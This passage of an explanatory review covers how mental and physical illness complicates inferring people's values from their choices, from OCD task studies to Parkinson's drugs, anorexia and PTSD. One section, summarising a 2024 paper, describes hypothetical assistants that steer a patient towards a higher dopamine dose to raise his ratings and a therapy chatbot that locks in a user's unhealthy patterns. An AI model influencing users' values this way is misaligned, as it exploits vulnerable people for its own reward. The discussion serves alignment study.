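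Liebenow and colleagues raise wider doubts about the dopamine theory. They note that dopamine signals in the human brain also seem to track prediction errors, but that nobody had shown they follow this particular formula. They also think the formula handles punishment badly. It treats harm as negative reward, but dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that they can't slow down much further to signal a large harm. This is a serious gap in a theory of addiction, because people with addictions keep using drugs despite the harm.

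The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2004) argue that the mistake occurs when the person acts. In their model, a person is usually in a "cold" state and chooses sensibly, but cues can trigger a "hot" state in which the person takes the drug regardless of their preferences. Past use makes the hot state more likely. People know this, so in the cold state they can decide to avoid cues or enter rehabilitation.

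Suppose a man would rather not drink, but he passes a pub on his way home, and on 60% of evenings the sight of it triggers the hot state, in which he drinks. An observer who assumes noisy rationality would infer that he prefers drinking to not drinking. If he starts taking a longer route home to avoid the pub, the observer would have to conclude that he also enjoys a longer walk. Bernheim and Rangel avoid both conclusions by treating his hot-state actions as mistakes and his cold-state choices as a guide to his welfare. They keep his preferences and expectations the same and change only the part of the planner that carries out a decision.

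Their paper draws on brain research but reports no experiment, and the payment trials are hard to reconcile with its central assumption. If incentives have no influence in the hot state, vouchers can work only by giving people in the cold state a reason to avoid cues. Some patients probably did avoid them, but it seems likely that some also met a cue, thought of the money and held back.

### Compulsion and goal-directed control

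Someone who checks a locked door for the tenth time knows that it is locked. Many researchers attribute the repeated checking to weak goal-directed control, which leaves people more dependent on habit. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes two ways of testing goal-directed control in animals. Rats first learn to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. In an outcome-devaluation test, the researchers let the rats eat their fill of one food, then offer both actions without delivering any food. Goal-directed rats choose the action that earned the other food. In a contingency-degradation test, one of the foods arrives whether or not the rat does anything, and goal-directed rats stop performing the action that used to earn it.

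Claire Gillan and colleagues adapted the first test for people in 2014. They trained patients with OCD and healthy volunteers to press pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. After long training, the patients were more likely than the volunteers to keep pressing the pedal that had protected the disconnected wrist. An observer who assumed that people act to achieve outcomes would conclude that the patients still wanted to prevent a shock that could no longer happen.

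For larger studies, researchers mostly use the two-step task. On each of 200 turns, a volunteer picks one of two symbols. One symbol leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and an orange screen 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The volunteer then picks between two more symbols, each with a slowly changing chance of paying 25 cents. Suppose someone picks the symbol that usually leads to blue, lands on orange by chance and wins. If they repeat whatever paid off, they will pick the same first symbol again. If they use what they know about the task, they are more likely to switch, because the other symbol leads to orange more often. Researchers call the second pattern model-based learning and use it as a measure of goal-directed control.

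In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) gave this task and a set of questionnaires to members of the public online. Among 548 people, model-based learning was 14% lower for each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms, a result that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). They found the same link in a new sample of 1,413 people, along with similar links for eating disorders, impulsivity and alcohol addiction, but not for depression or anxiety. They then sorted the 209 questionnaire items into three groups of symptoms that tend to occur together. Model-based learning was 17% lower for each standard deviation increase in one of these groups, compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought.

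The finding has held up in patients. *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes an early study in which people with OCD, binge eating or stimulant abuse all showed less model-based learning than healthy people. But in 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both, *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* reports that weaker planning was predicted by how compulsive patients said they were, not by whether they had an OCD diagnosis. A value learner would therefore gain little by adjusting its model of a person based only on an OCD diagnosis.

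It is less clear what the task measures. Wouter Kool and colleagues (2016) showed that in the original version, planning ahead earns hardly any more money than repeating what paid off, so someone who doesn't plan may be sensibly saving effort. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) gave volunteers fuller instructions and found that nearly all of them behaved like planners. Some people in earlier studies may therefore have seemed to act from habit because they misunderstood the rules. Edward Patzelt and colleagues (2019) found that larger rewards increased planning in people with severe symptoms as well as those with mild ones, so at least some of the weakness in planning responds to incentives, as Caplan would expect.

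Weak planning is also different from strong habit. An hour of choosing symbols is probably too short to form a habit like checking the door every night. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* argues that the two ideas are compatible, because people who plan less may rely more on what they learned earlier. But habits are hard to produce in a laboratory. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to make people's actions more habitual through extra training and failed every time. There is therefore fairly good evidence that compulsive people plan less in this task, but weaker evidence that habits drive their compulsions.

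If the account is right, compulsion affects the planning step that works out an action's value from its present consequences, so the person relies instead on a value or response learned from past experience. Their behaviour then reflects what used to be worth doing, and may be poor evidence of what they want now.

### Anxiety and pessimistic planning

People with anxiety often avoid situations that are several steps away from any danger. This is puzzling because a danger that someone can avoid later is little reason to act now. A pedestrian who will wait for the green light has no need to stay indoors to escape the traffic. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, suggest that anxious people plan as if they will fail to protect themselves when the time comes. In simplified form, with each action leading to one known situation, their formula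 is

value of an action = reward now + γ × [w × value of the best next action + (1 − w) × value of the worst next action].

The weight w measures a person's confidence in their own later choices. With w = 1 they expect to choose well, and with w = 0 they expect to do the worst thing available. In the model this pessimism is mistaken, because the person takes the action they rate highest at every step.

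Suppose a woman would get 3 units of pleasure from arriving at a party. If the evening turned unpleasant, she could leave, which is worth 0, or stay and suffer a humiliation worth −10. With γ = 1, an optimist values going at 3 because she knows she would leave. A pessimist with w = 0.5 values going at 3 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2, so she stays at home. Her dread also affects earlier decisions. Accepting the invitation leads to a choice between going, at −2, and staying at home, at 0. She values accepting at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so she declines the invitation as soon as it arrives. She likes parties and dislikes humiliation as much as the optimist does, and differs only in how she forecasts her own later choices.

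Zorowitz and colleagues tested the idea with computer simulations. In one, the simulated person earns money by pumping up a balloon and loses it all if the balloon bursts. More pessimistic planners stopped earlier, as anxious people do in the real task. The paper also cites an experiment by Fung and colleagues (2019) as evidence that could separate this account from a general fear of loss. Volunteers decided when to flee from virtual predators, and more anxious people fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones. The pessimistic model predicts this difference because only a slow predator leaves time for later decisions.

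A simpler rival explanation is that the woman avoids the party because she minds humiliation more than other people do, and her forecast may be accurate. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* reports that people whom the task made more anxious gave punishments more weight relative to rewards. The link appeared in both the first sample and a replication sample, but it was weak in each (correlations of about −0.10). An observer would need to know which explanation was right, because this one gives her an unusual reward function and the other gives her an ordinary one.

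Researchers have found little sign that anxiety weakens planning in general. *Experimentally induced and real-world anxiety have no demonstrable effect on goal-directed behaviour* describes two experiments in which making people anxious did not affect their performance on the two-step task. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* suggests that the task may be too simple to show the problem. It cites *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, a study in which volunteers had to pursue a reward on some turns and avoid a punishment on others. Those who worried more in daily life found it harder to ignore the punishment when it no longer mattered. The study presents this link as preliminary because it came from an exploratory analysis.

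Pessimism about one's own choices can also be justified. If the woman froze at the last three parties and could not leave, w = 0.5 may be a fair forecast. An observer cannot call her plan mistaken without knowing what she would do once the evening turned unpleasant.

### Depression and plans cut short

Most plans have too many branches for anyone to check them all, so people have to ignore some. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people do this by pruning, which means they stop considering a route when they reach a large loss. In the task, 46 healthy volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons, and each move won or lost points. A sequence of eight moves gave 256 possible routes.

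The volunteers pruned even when it cost them money. Suppose one route loses 70 points and then wins 140, a total of 70, while another loses 20 and then wins 20, a total of 0. Someone who stops thinking at the large loss 60% of the time counts only 40% of the gain that follows it. They value the first route at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, which is less than 0, so they choose the second. Huys and colleagues estimated that 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere. People pruned as much when it lost them money as when it was harmless, which suggests that they did so by reflex rather than by calculating that it would save effort. Disliking losses more than they liked gains did not explain the result.

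Volunteers with more symptoms of depression also pruned more, though all of their symptoms were mild. This result could explain why a depressed person might turn down something that starts badly and ends well, such as a course of treatment or a difficult conversation. But the theory behind the experiment predicts that people prune less once they become ill. According to the theory, people prone to depression rely heavily on pruning to keep painful possibilities out of mind. When pruning weakens during an episode, they think through more of the bad outcomes and come to see the world as worse.

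Neither pattern appeared when some of the same researchers tested patients. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, compared 30 depressed people who were not taking medication with 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned to about the same extent. The data were nearly four times as likely under the hypothesis of no difference as under the alternative they tested. Pruning did not vary with the severity of depression either, and Faulkner and colleagues say that their later studies did not reproduce the correlation from 2012. The patients had fairly mild depression and the samples were small, so a difference could still exist in more severely ill people. Pruning may matter more in methamphetamine use disorder, since *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use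 Disorder* reports more of it in people with that condition.

The same choices could also come from pessimism. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that a person may think the whole route through and avoid the large loss because they expect to choose badly afterwards and never win the points back. To tell the two apart, they propose changing how much people can recover after the loss. A pessimist should respond to the change, while someone who has stopped thinking at the loss shouldn't. But in the pruning model people stop only some of the time, which makes the test less decisive. In the example above, raising the later gain from 140 to 200 changes the value of the first route from −14 to +10, so even someone who prunes would switch to it.

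Pruning changes which possible futures a person considers without changing how much they value each outcome. An observer who assumed a complete search would wrongly conclude that a person who avoided the first route hated losing 70 points or cared little about winning 140. Healthy people prune too, so a value model that ignored pruning would be wrong in this way about nearly everyone. The patient data so far contain no evidence that depressed people prune more or less than anyone else.

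## The view that illness changes what a person wants

On another view, some illnesses change a person's values, whereas pruning, pessimism and weak control leave them as they were. If so, the person who now accepts four invitations out of ten has no hidden, healthy wish to go out, and an observer is right to take their choices at face value. The best evidence for this view comes from physical illness, because doctors can identify an infection, a drug or a brain tumour without looking at what the patient chooses.

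### Lost ability, higher cost and changed appeal

A gardener may stop digging because a stroke has left him unable to hold a spade, because lung disease leaves him gasping after a few minutes, or because gardens no longer interest him. The stroke makes digging impossible and the lung disease makes it harder, but only the loss of interest changes how much a garden appeals to him.

Ordinary illness does change what appeals to people. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that upsets the stomach. A few weeks later she let them choose between more of that ice cream and a game. 21% chose the ice cream, against 67% and 73% in two comparison groups.

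Illness can also create a want. Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter (1940) described a three-year-old boy who craved salt and ate large amounts of it. He had an undiagnosed disease of the adrenal glands that made his body lose salt. The hospital gave him an ordinary diet, and he died about a week later. The disease had caused his craving, and the craving had been keeping him alive, so it isn't always right to correct a want that comes from illness.

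Cost and appeal are easy to confuse because either can turn a yes into a no. A simple model of an offer that takes effort is

value of the offer = ρ × reward − κ × effort,

where ρ is reward sensitivity and κ is how much the person minds each unit of effort. With ρ = 1 and κ = 2, an offer of 12 apples for 5 units of effort is worth 12 − 10 = 2, so the person tends to accept. If illness raises κ to 3, the offer is worth −3. If illness instead lowers ρ to 0.75, it is worth −1. The person now tends to refuse in both cases, but the pattern across many offers differs. A higher κ mostly spoils offers that take a lot of effort, and a lower ρ mostly spoils offers with large rewards.

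### Inflammation and willingness to work

Researchers can make healthy people ill for a few hours by injecting endotoxin, a fragment of bacteria that sets off an immune response without an infection. In *Effort but not Reward Sensitivity is Altered by Acute Sickness* (2017), Draper, Koch and colleagues gave endotoxin to 14 young men and salt water to 15 others. The men then accepted or refused offers of 1 to 15 apples, each worth 3 cents, for squeezing a grip at 10% to 80% of their full strength. The 100 offers in each session covered every combination of five rewards and five levels of effort, and the men had to carry out 26 of their decisions.

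Two hours after the injection, the sick men accepted fewer of the hardest offers than the others did. Their response to the number of apples did not change significantly. They could still manage every squeeze and did not rate the squeezing as more demanding, so the illness hadn't simply made them weak. The difference between the groups had disappeared by five hours. This looks like a temporary rise in κ, but the finding is fragile. It fell just short of significance (p = 0.054) when Draper and colleagues adjusted for how hard the men said they had to work, and the men could probably tell from their symptoms which injection they had received.

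Other trials have found different effects. In an earlier experiment by Julie Lasselin and colleagues, which Draper and colleagues describe, volunteers chose between an easy task for a small reward and a hard task for a larger one. Endotoxin did not reduce how often they chose the hard task, and they favoured it more when the chance of winning was high. The volunteers could not choose to do nothing, and they were tested four hours after the injection, when they may have been recovering.

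Boyle, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Inflammation-induced depressed mood and reward responsivity as a function of age*, found a change in reward sensitivity instead. They gave 93 healthy women either a lower dose of endotoxin or a placebo. The women could press a button 30 times for $1 or 100 times for between $1.24 and $4.30. Endotoxin made women aged 25 to 44 less likely to choose the harder task when it paid well, but not when it paid little. It had no such effect on women aged 60 to 80. In the model above, this looks like a fall in ρ, although less consistent choices could also explain the weaker response to money.

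The newest trial partly supports this view. Chat, Hansson and colleagues (2026), in *Obesity, low-grade inflammation, and inflammatory response to immune challenge*, tested 35 adults, nearly all of them once on endotoxin and once on placebo. They found no overall effect of endotoxin on how often people chose the hard task. But people whose blood showed a stronger response to endotoxin were less influenced by the size of the reward. On the placebo day, people with more long-standing, low-level inflammation were less willing to work.

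An immune response can therefore change what people will do for a reward within two hours, but the results of these small trials conflict on whether it mainly affects their response to effort or to reward. Either change might help a sick person save energy. *The High Costs of Low-Grade Inflammation* cites an estimate that chronic inflammation raises the body's energy use by up to 10%, which leaves less for everything else. A feverish person who would rather lie down than earn 45 cents may be choosing well for the state they are in. But the same change can last for years in someone with a chronic disease, so the observer never sees how they chose before they became ill.

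### Pain and fatigue

About one person in five worldwide lives with chronic pain, according to *Differences in Learning and Persistency Characterizing Behavior in Chronic Pain*. Pain gives people a reason to avoid many actions, as it does for the man with arthritis, but it may also change how they weigh the future. *The role of chronic pain and pain anxiety in delay discounting* (Białaszek, Mizak and colleagues, 2023) compared people with and without chronic pain, 255 in all, and found that those with chronic pain discounted pain-related outcomes more steeply, meaning that delay reduced the weight they gave those outcomes by more. Someone like this might put off a back operation because the pain of recovery would come next week and the relief next year. A comparison between groups can't show that the pain caused the difference. It also isn't obvious that steep discounting is a change in values,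 since Becker and Murphy count it as a preference and Gruber and Kőszegi count some of it as an error.

Studies of risk point more towards a fault in learning or planning. The Iowa Gambling Task has four decks of cards. Two pay well on each card but lose money overall because of occasional large penalties, and the other two pay less but come out ahead. *Beyond pain* (Hess, Haimovici and colleagues, 2014) reports that people with chronic pain choose from the losing decks more often than healthy people and switch between decks more. It suggests that pain and low mood use up the mental control the task requires. Players have to discover which decks lose money, and someone who keeps switching may not have worked it out. An observer who inferred values from these patients' choices would conclude that they liked big wins enough to accept the overall losses, even if they had not learned which decks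 lose.

Tiredness can change choices much faster. Tanja Müller and colleagues (2021) asked healthy volunteers to choose repeatedly between resting and squeezing a grip for points. The volunteers became less willing to work as they went on. Rest restored some of that willingness, but part of the decline built up despite the rest. A single fixed κ would not fit even a healthy person's choices over an hour, and κ probably varies more in someone with a fatiguing illness.

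### Parkinson's disease and dopamine drugs

The clearest evidence of new wants comes from a treatment for Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys neurons that make dopamine, and many patients take dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine. Some of these patients develop impulse control disorders, including compulsive gambling, buying, eating and sexual behaviour.

Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years. They estimated that 46% of those who began without an impulse control disorder would develop one within five years. The figure was 51.5% among patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4% among those who never had. Higher agonist doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders. Levodopa, the other main drug for Parkinson's, was not strongly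 linked to them.

Estimates of how many Parkinson's patients have an impulse control disorder at any one time range from 3.5% to 58.3% in the studies that *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* cites. Studies also count different behaviours, which are not equally common. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, 23.2% of patients reported binge eating, 15.1% compulsive shopping and 4.2% pathological gambling. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found the disorders in 12.7% of patients and 1.6% of a healthy comparison group.

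The disorders gradually resolved in Corvol's patients after they stopped taking the agonist. However, Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg (2010) found that 5 of 26 patients who reduced or stopped an agonist had withdrawal symptoms such as panic, low mood and craving for the drug. All five had an impulse control disorder. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson and RBD* (2019), a study of early Parkinson's, found that many of the problem behaviours persisted or got worse, and that mood and social support affected their severity.

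A want can depend on the state of the body and still be the only want the person has at the time. A hungry man stops wanting food after lunch, but he did want it before. In the same way, a man who stops gambling within months of stopping a drug may have had no hidden preference against gambling while he took it. If he enjoyed his evenings at the casino and saw nothing wrong with them, this view describes him well. If he hid his losses and begged his wife to take his bank card, Sripada's account fits better, and Robinson and Berridge would say that the drug had raised his wanting without raising his liking. The prevalence figures don't distinguish these cases because they count the behaviour, whatever the patient thinks of it.

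### Frontal brain damage and dementia

Changes after brain damage often last. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio (1985) described an accountant, known as EVR, who lost parts of both frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. His intelligence stayed well above average and he could reason about moral problems. Yet he went bankrupt in a risky business venture, divorced twice and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1994) found that patients with similar damage keep choosing from the losing decks in the Iowa Gambling Task. EVR might have cared less about money and marriage than before, but his trouble choosing a restaurant suggests that his ability to plan was impaired.

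Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow (2003) reported the case of a 40-year-old teacher who began to collect child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter. He had a tumour pressing on the right side of his frontal lobes. The urges disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour and returned when it regrew. He knew throughout that his behaviour was wrong, so the tumour may have released an urge he could no longer restrain, rather than changed what he valued on reflection.

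Frontotemporal dementia, which destroys the front and sides of the brain, produces both a loss of control and a change in what patients care about. Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) found that 16 of 28 patients had committed acts such as assault, traffic offences or unwanted sexual approaches, compared with 2 of 28 patients with Alzheimer's disease. When questioned, the 16 knew that the acts were wrong and said they couldn't stop themselves. They expressed remorse but showed little concern about the consequences. Their reported inability to stop fits a loss of control, and their indifference to the consequences fits a change in what they cared about.

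Bruce Miller and colleagues (2001) found clearer examples of changed tastes. Of 72 patients with frontotemporal dementia, seven had changed dramatically in matters such as dress, politics or religion. One woman who had worn designer clothes and loved French restaurants came to prefer cheap clothes and fast food. Nothing in her behaviour suggests that she was struggling against an urge for fast food. Her disease only progresses, so nobody can wait for her earlier tastes to return. Her family may remember what she used to like, but they would be describing a past preference, not a hidden one she still holds.

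### Anorexia and "pathological values"

Anorexia nervosa, in which people restrict what they eat until they are dangerously thin, is a hard case for psychiatry. Evans explains in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values* that clinicians call the disorder egosyntonic because patients endorse its symptoms on reflection. A woman with anorexia may defend her thinness as an achievement, whereas someone with OCD who feels compelled to wash usually wants to be rid of the urge.

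Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents for *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*. The patients also took the MacArthur test, a structured interview that checks whether someone can understand the facts about a treatment, apply them to their own case, reason about them and state a choice. Patients could pass while saying that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive. They knew that starvation could kill them, but some did not think this was a good enough reason to eat. Tan and colleagues also found that patients sometimes had difficulty processing information, but this finding was separate from the change in their priorities.

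Tan and colleagues called these "pathological values". They claim that the disorder produces the high value a patient puts on thinness. If so, a refusal of treatment based on that value may not express what she herself cares about, and she may lack decision-making capacity even though she passes the usual test.

Critics say that judgements of capacity in anorexia are circular, an objection set out in *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa*. A doctor considers a patient's values pathological because she has anorexia, and diagnoses anorexia partly because she fears gaining weight. Every refusal of treatment then confirms both the illness and the incapacity, and nothing she says in defence of her choice can count in her favour. Some evidence suggests that assessors' views of patients' values influence their judgements of capacity. Takimoto (2022),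 in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, presented a case to 223 physicians in Japan, Britain and the United States. Between 23% and 35% in each country thought that patients with anorexia lack capacity, and those who did gave more weight to pathological values.

Evidence from outside the patient's choices could help avoid circular reasoning about whether illness has changed what they want. In the 1940s Ancel Keys and colleagues kept 36 healthy men on about half their usual food for 24 weeks. The men lost about a quarter of their weight, became obsessed with food and lost interest in sex and company. Starvation therefore changes what people care about, whatever they valued before. But it made those men want food more, so it can't explain why someone with anorexia values thinness. The timing of a change is also weak evidence on its own. After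 a religious conversion or the birth of a child, a person can come to value something above their own survival within weeks, and people don't generally consider a parent who would die for their baby unable to make decisions.

The philosopher Demian Whiting (2009) objected to a different step. He argued that pathological values don't take away the ability to make a decision, so doctors would need some other justification for overruling such a patient. Tan, Stewart and Hope (2009) replied in *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept* that the research was meant to give the debate about capacity an empirical basis. Their later work with the philosopher Louis Charland proposed a less loaded description. In *Anorexia Nervosa as a Passion*, Charland defines a passion as a long-lasting emotional condition, built around a fixed idea, that organises a person's life in pursuit of a goal. This describes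 a change in the whole reward function without saying that the result is wrong, though many ambitious athletes and artists seem to meet the definition too.

Some of the same patients also fit the control view. *Problems of Control* points out that people in Tan's studies reported great difficulty eating and accepting treatment even when they wanted to. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women for *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, and all agreed that doctors should override a refusal to save a life. Many had resisted treatment at the time and were grateful for it afterwards. A patient may both value thinness and be unable to act on her wish to eat, and the balance between the two may shift from month to month.

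### When the reward function can change

If illness changes what people want, an AI system that has measured someone's values correctly still has to decide which of those values to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food, so the assistant has to go against one of her two requests.

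The usual model of a decision-maker, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the situation. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have. θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the model also applies to someone whose illness has changed only what they expect.

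Consider a man with Parkinson's disease whose assistant can encourage him to ask for a higher dose of his dopamine agonist. This example ignores the dose's effect on his movement. On the low dose, he spends his evenings at home, and he rates an evening at home at 1 and an evening of gambling at −3. On the high dose, he gambles every evening and rates that at 3, while an evening at home would bore him and rate 0. Ten evenings at home are therefore worth 10 by his low-dose values and 0 by his high-dose values. Ten evenings of gambling are worth −30 by his low-dose values and 30 by his high-dose values.

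Suppose the assistant tries to maximise how he rates each evening at the time. Encouraging the higher dose scores 30 and leaving him alone scores 10, so it encourages the higher dose. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified case in which the person can change only once. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

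Using his initial values avoids this result only if he starts on the low dose. If the assistant learns his values while he is on the high dose, it will try to keep him gambling. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns the values of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns when the user might otherwise have come to question them.

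They compare eight objectives that a designer might mean by "serve the person's values":

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making them easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in whatever they wanted then |
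| Natural shifts | Those they would have held without the system | Gives up on improving their values, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development alone | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
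| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every one they could come to hold | Often permits only doing nothing |

An economist might try to avoid the choice by giving the man one fixed reward function that takes the dose as an input, as Becker and Murphy do with past consumption. That function would correctly predict that he gambles on the high dose and stays at home on the low one. But Carroll and colleagues point out that adding θ to the description of his situation leaves the normative question open. Someone still has to decide whether a contented evening of gambling on the high dose is better than a contented evening at home on the low one, and his choices at each dose can't determine the answer.

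The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, looks the most cautious. It allows the system to act only if every reward function the person could have rates the result at least as highly as inaction. For the man on the low dose, this blocks the assistant from encouraging a higher one, because that conflicts with his present values. If he is already on the high dose, inaction means more gambling, but the rule also blocks any attempt to lower the dose, because that conflicts with his high-dose values. To help him at that point, a designer has to favour one set of his values over another, for example by asking what he endorses when he is well.

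## The view that trauma teaches expectations, not values

A change in what someone expects can look exactly like a change in what they want. Medical Xpress' *Brain biomarkers identify those at risk of severe PTSD symptoms* (2019) gives the example of a rubbish bin, which might contain a bomb in a war zone. A soldier who learned to avoid bins there may still cross the road to avoid one at home, though he wants the same thing as before, to get home safely. On this view, trauma mostly changes what people expect, and they choose sensibly given those expectations. A model of the soldier's values should therefore correct his belief about bins and leave his values unchanged. The same may apply to the person who accepts four invitations out of ten.

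Much of the evidence comes from people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which can follow combat, assault or a serious accident. People with PTSD relive the event in intrusive memories, avoid reminders of it and stay on guard against danger.

### How avoidance preserves a false belief

The woman who walks home by the river, because someone once robbed her on the shorter street, shows how a false belief can last. Suppose the street is either ordinary, with one robbery in 1,000 walks, or dangerous, with one in ten. Before the robbery she thought there was a 2% chance that it was dangerous. Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

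P(dangerous, given one robbery) = (0.02 × 0.1) ÷ (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.67.

A single robbery has raised her estimate from 2% to 67%, and she reasoned correctly. She now expects about a 6.7% chance of robbery on each walk. If she counts a robbery as a loss of 100 units and the longer route as a loss of 1, the street has an expected loss of 6.7, so she takes the longer route by the river.

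Suppose the street is in fact ordinary. Each safe walk along it would lower her estimate of the chance that it is dangerous a little, because safe walks are slightly more common on ordinary streets than on dangerous ones. After 29 safe walks, her estimate would be 9%, and the short cut would be worth taking. But she never takes it, so her estimate stays at 67%.

An observer who knew that the street was ordinary, and assumed that she knew it too, would get her values wrong. At one robbery in 1,000 walks, the detour is worthwhile only if she would lose at least 1,000 units in a robbery, ten times her real loss. The observer would have to conclude either that she minds robbery that much or that she loves the river.

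If she will walk home every evening for another year, avoiding the street is slightly worse on average than trying it and giving up only if someone robs her again, because a safe short cut would save her time on every later evening. But that plan gives her roughly a three-in-four chance of a second robbery, and few people would call her irrational for turning it down.

Peter Lovibond and colleagues (2009) produced the same effect in a laboratory. Volunteers learned that certain signals predicted an electric shock and that pressing a button prevented it. The researchers then stopped giving shocks. Volunteers who had no button during this phase learned that the signal was now safe. Those who could still press the button went on expecting a shock when the researchers later took it away. Russell Fazio and colleagues (2004) found something similar in a computer game where players could learn whether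 a type of bean was good or bad only by eating it. Players who wrongly thought a type was bad stopped eating it, so they never discovered their mistake.

Exposure therapy can break this circle by having patients face what they fear, as the treatment for OCD does. Alyson Zalta and colleagues (2014) followed 64 women with PTSD through this treatment. Beliefs such as "the world is dangerous" weakened before symptoms eased, as we would expect if the beliefs were driving the symptoms.

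### Learned helplessness

Trauma may also teach people that what they do makes little difference. In the classic experiment on learned helplessness, two rats receive shocks. One can end the shock for both by turning a wheel, and nothing the other does has any effect. The researchers then move the rats to a box where any rat can escape a shock by running to the other side. Rats that had the wheel learn to escape, and so do rats that had no earlier shocks, but the rats without control fail to learn. Both rats in each pair had the same shocks, so the difference must come from control.

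Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, turned helplessness into a prior belief, meaning a belief that someone brings to a situation before seeing any evidence from it. In their model, a person with little sense of control expects the same action to have a different result each time. For someone choosing between slot machines, the expected payout of a machine is

(α × average payout of an unknown machine + total payout seen so far) ÷ (α + number of tries).

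A person with a small α expects a machine to keep doing what it did before, while a person with a large α expects almost anything. Suppose an unknown machine gives 4.5 points on average and a new one has just given 8. With α = 0.1, the person expects about 7.7 points from another try. With α = 10, they expect about 4.8, so they have learned almost nothing from the good result. They also have less reason to explore, since finding a good machine is useful only if it stays good.

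Huys and colleagues tested the model on 15 people with major depression and 17 healthy people, who each played in 100 imaginary casino rooms. The depressed players were more likely to stay with a bad machine and to leave a good one. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about hopelessness played as if they had less control, especially in the last 50 rooms, where the machines were reliable after being erratic in the first 50. Loss of pleasure was associated with lower reward sensitivity instead. The researchers could correctly classify 83% of the players as depressed or healthy using only these two measures of play.

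That is a good way to separate "nothing I do matters" from "I don't care what happens", but the groups were small and Huys and colleagues called for an independent replication. Only the healthy players could win money, although the links with the questionnaires also appeared among the patients alone. The researchers had not selected the patients for trauma, so the experiment can't show that the patients learned their low expectations from uncontrollable events.

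The wider theory has had a mixed history. Chase (2021) notes in *Computing the Uncontrollable* that findings about helplessness in animals have not always carried over to people. Some experiments found that depressed people judged their control over events more accurately than others did, which is called depressive realism, but Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022) failed to replicate the original result. Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, who developed the theory of helplessness in the 1960s, reversed part of it in 2016. They now think that passivity is an animal's built-in response to prolonged harm and that the animal learns control rather than helplessness. If they are right, a helpless person may be missing a belief rather than holding a false one, though more experience of control would help in either case.

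### Learning about danger after combat

To study how trauma affects learning, Homan, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural computations of threat in the aftermath of combat trauma*, showed 54 combat veterans two mildly angry faces. One face was sometimes paired with an unpleasant stimulus, and halfway through the researchers paired the stimulus with the other face instead. Veterans with more PTSD symptoms gave more weight to surprises, as their bodily responses changed more when what followed a face differed from what they had expected.

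A surprise can affect learning in two ways. It can change what a person expects, and it can make them pay more attention to whatever happens next. Models represent the second effect with a quantity called associability, κ, which raises or lowers the learning rate, here written α:

new expectation = old expectation + α × κ × surprise

new κ = (1 − η) × old κ + η × size of the surprise.

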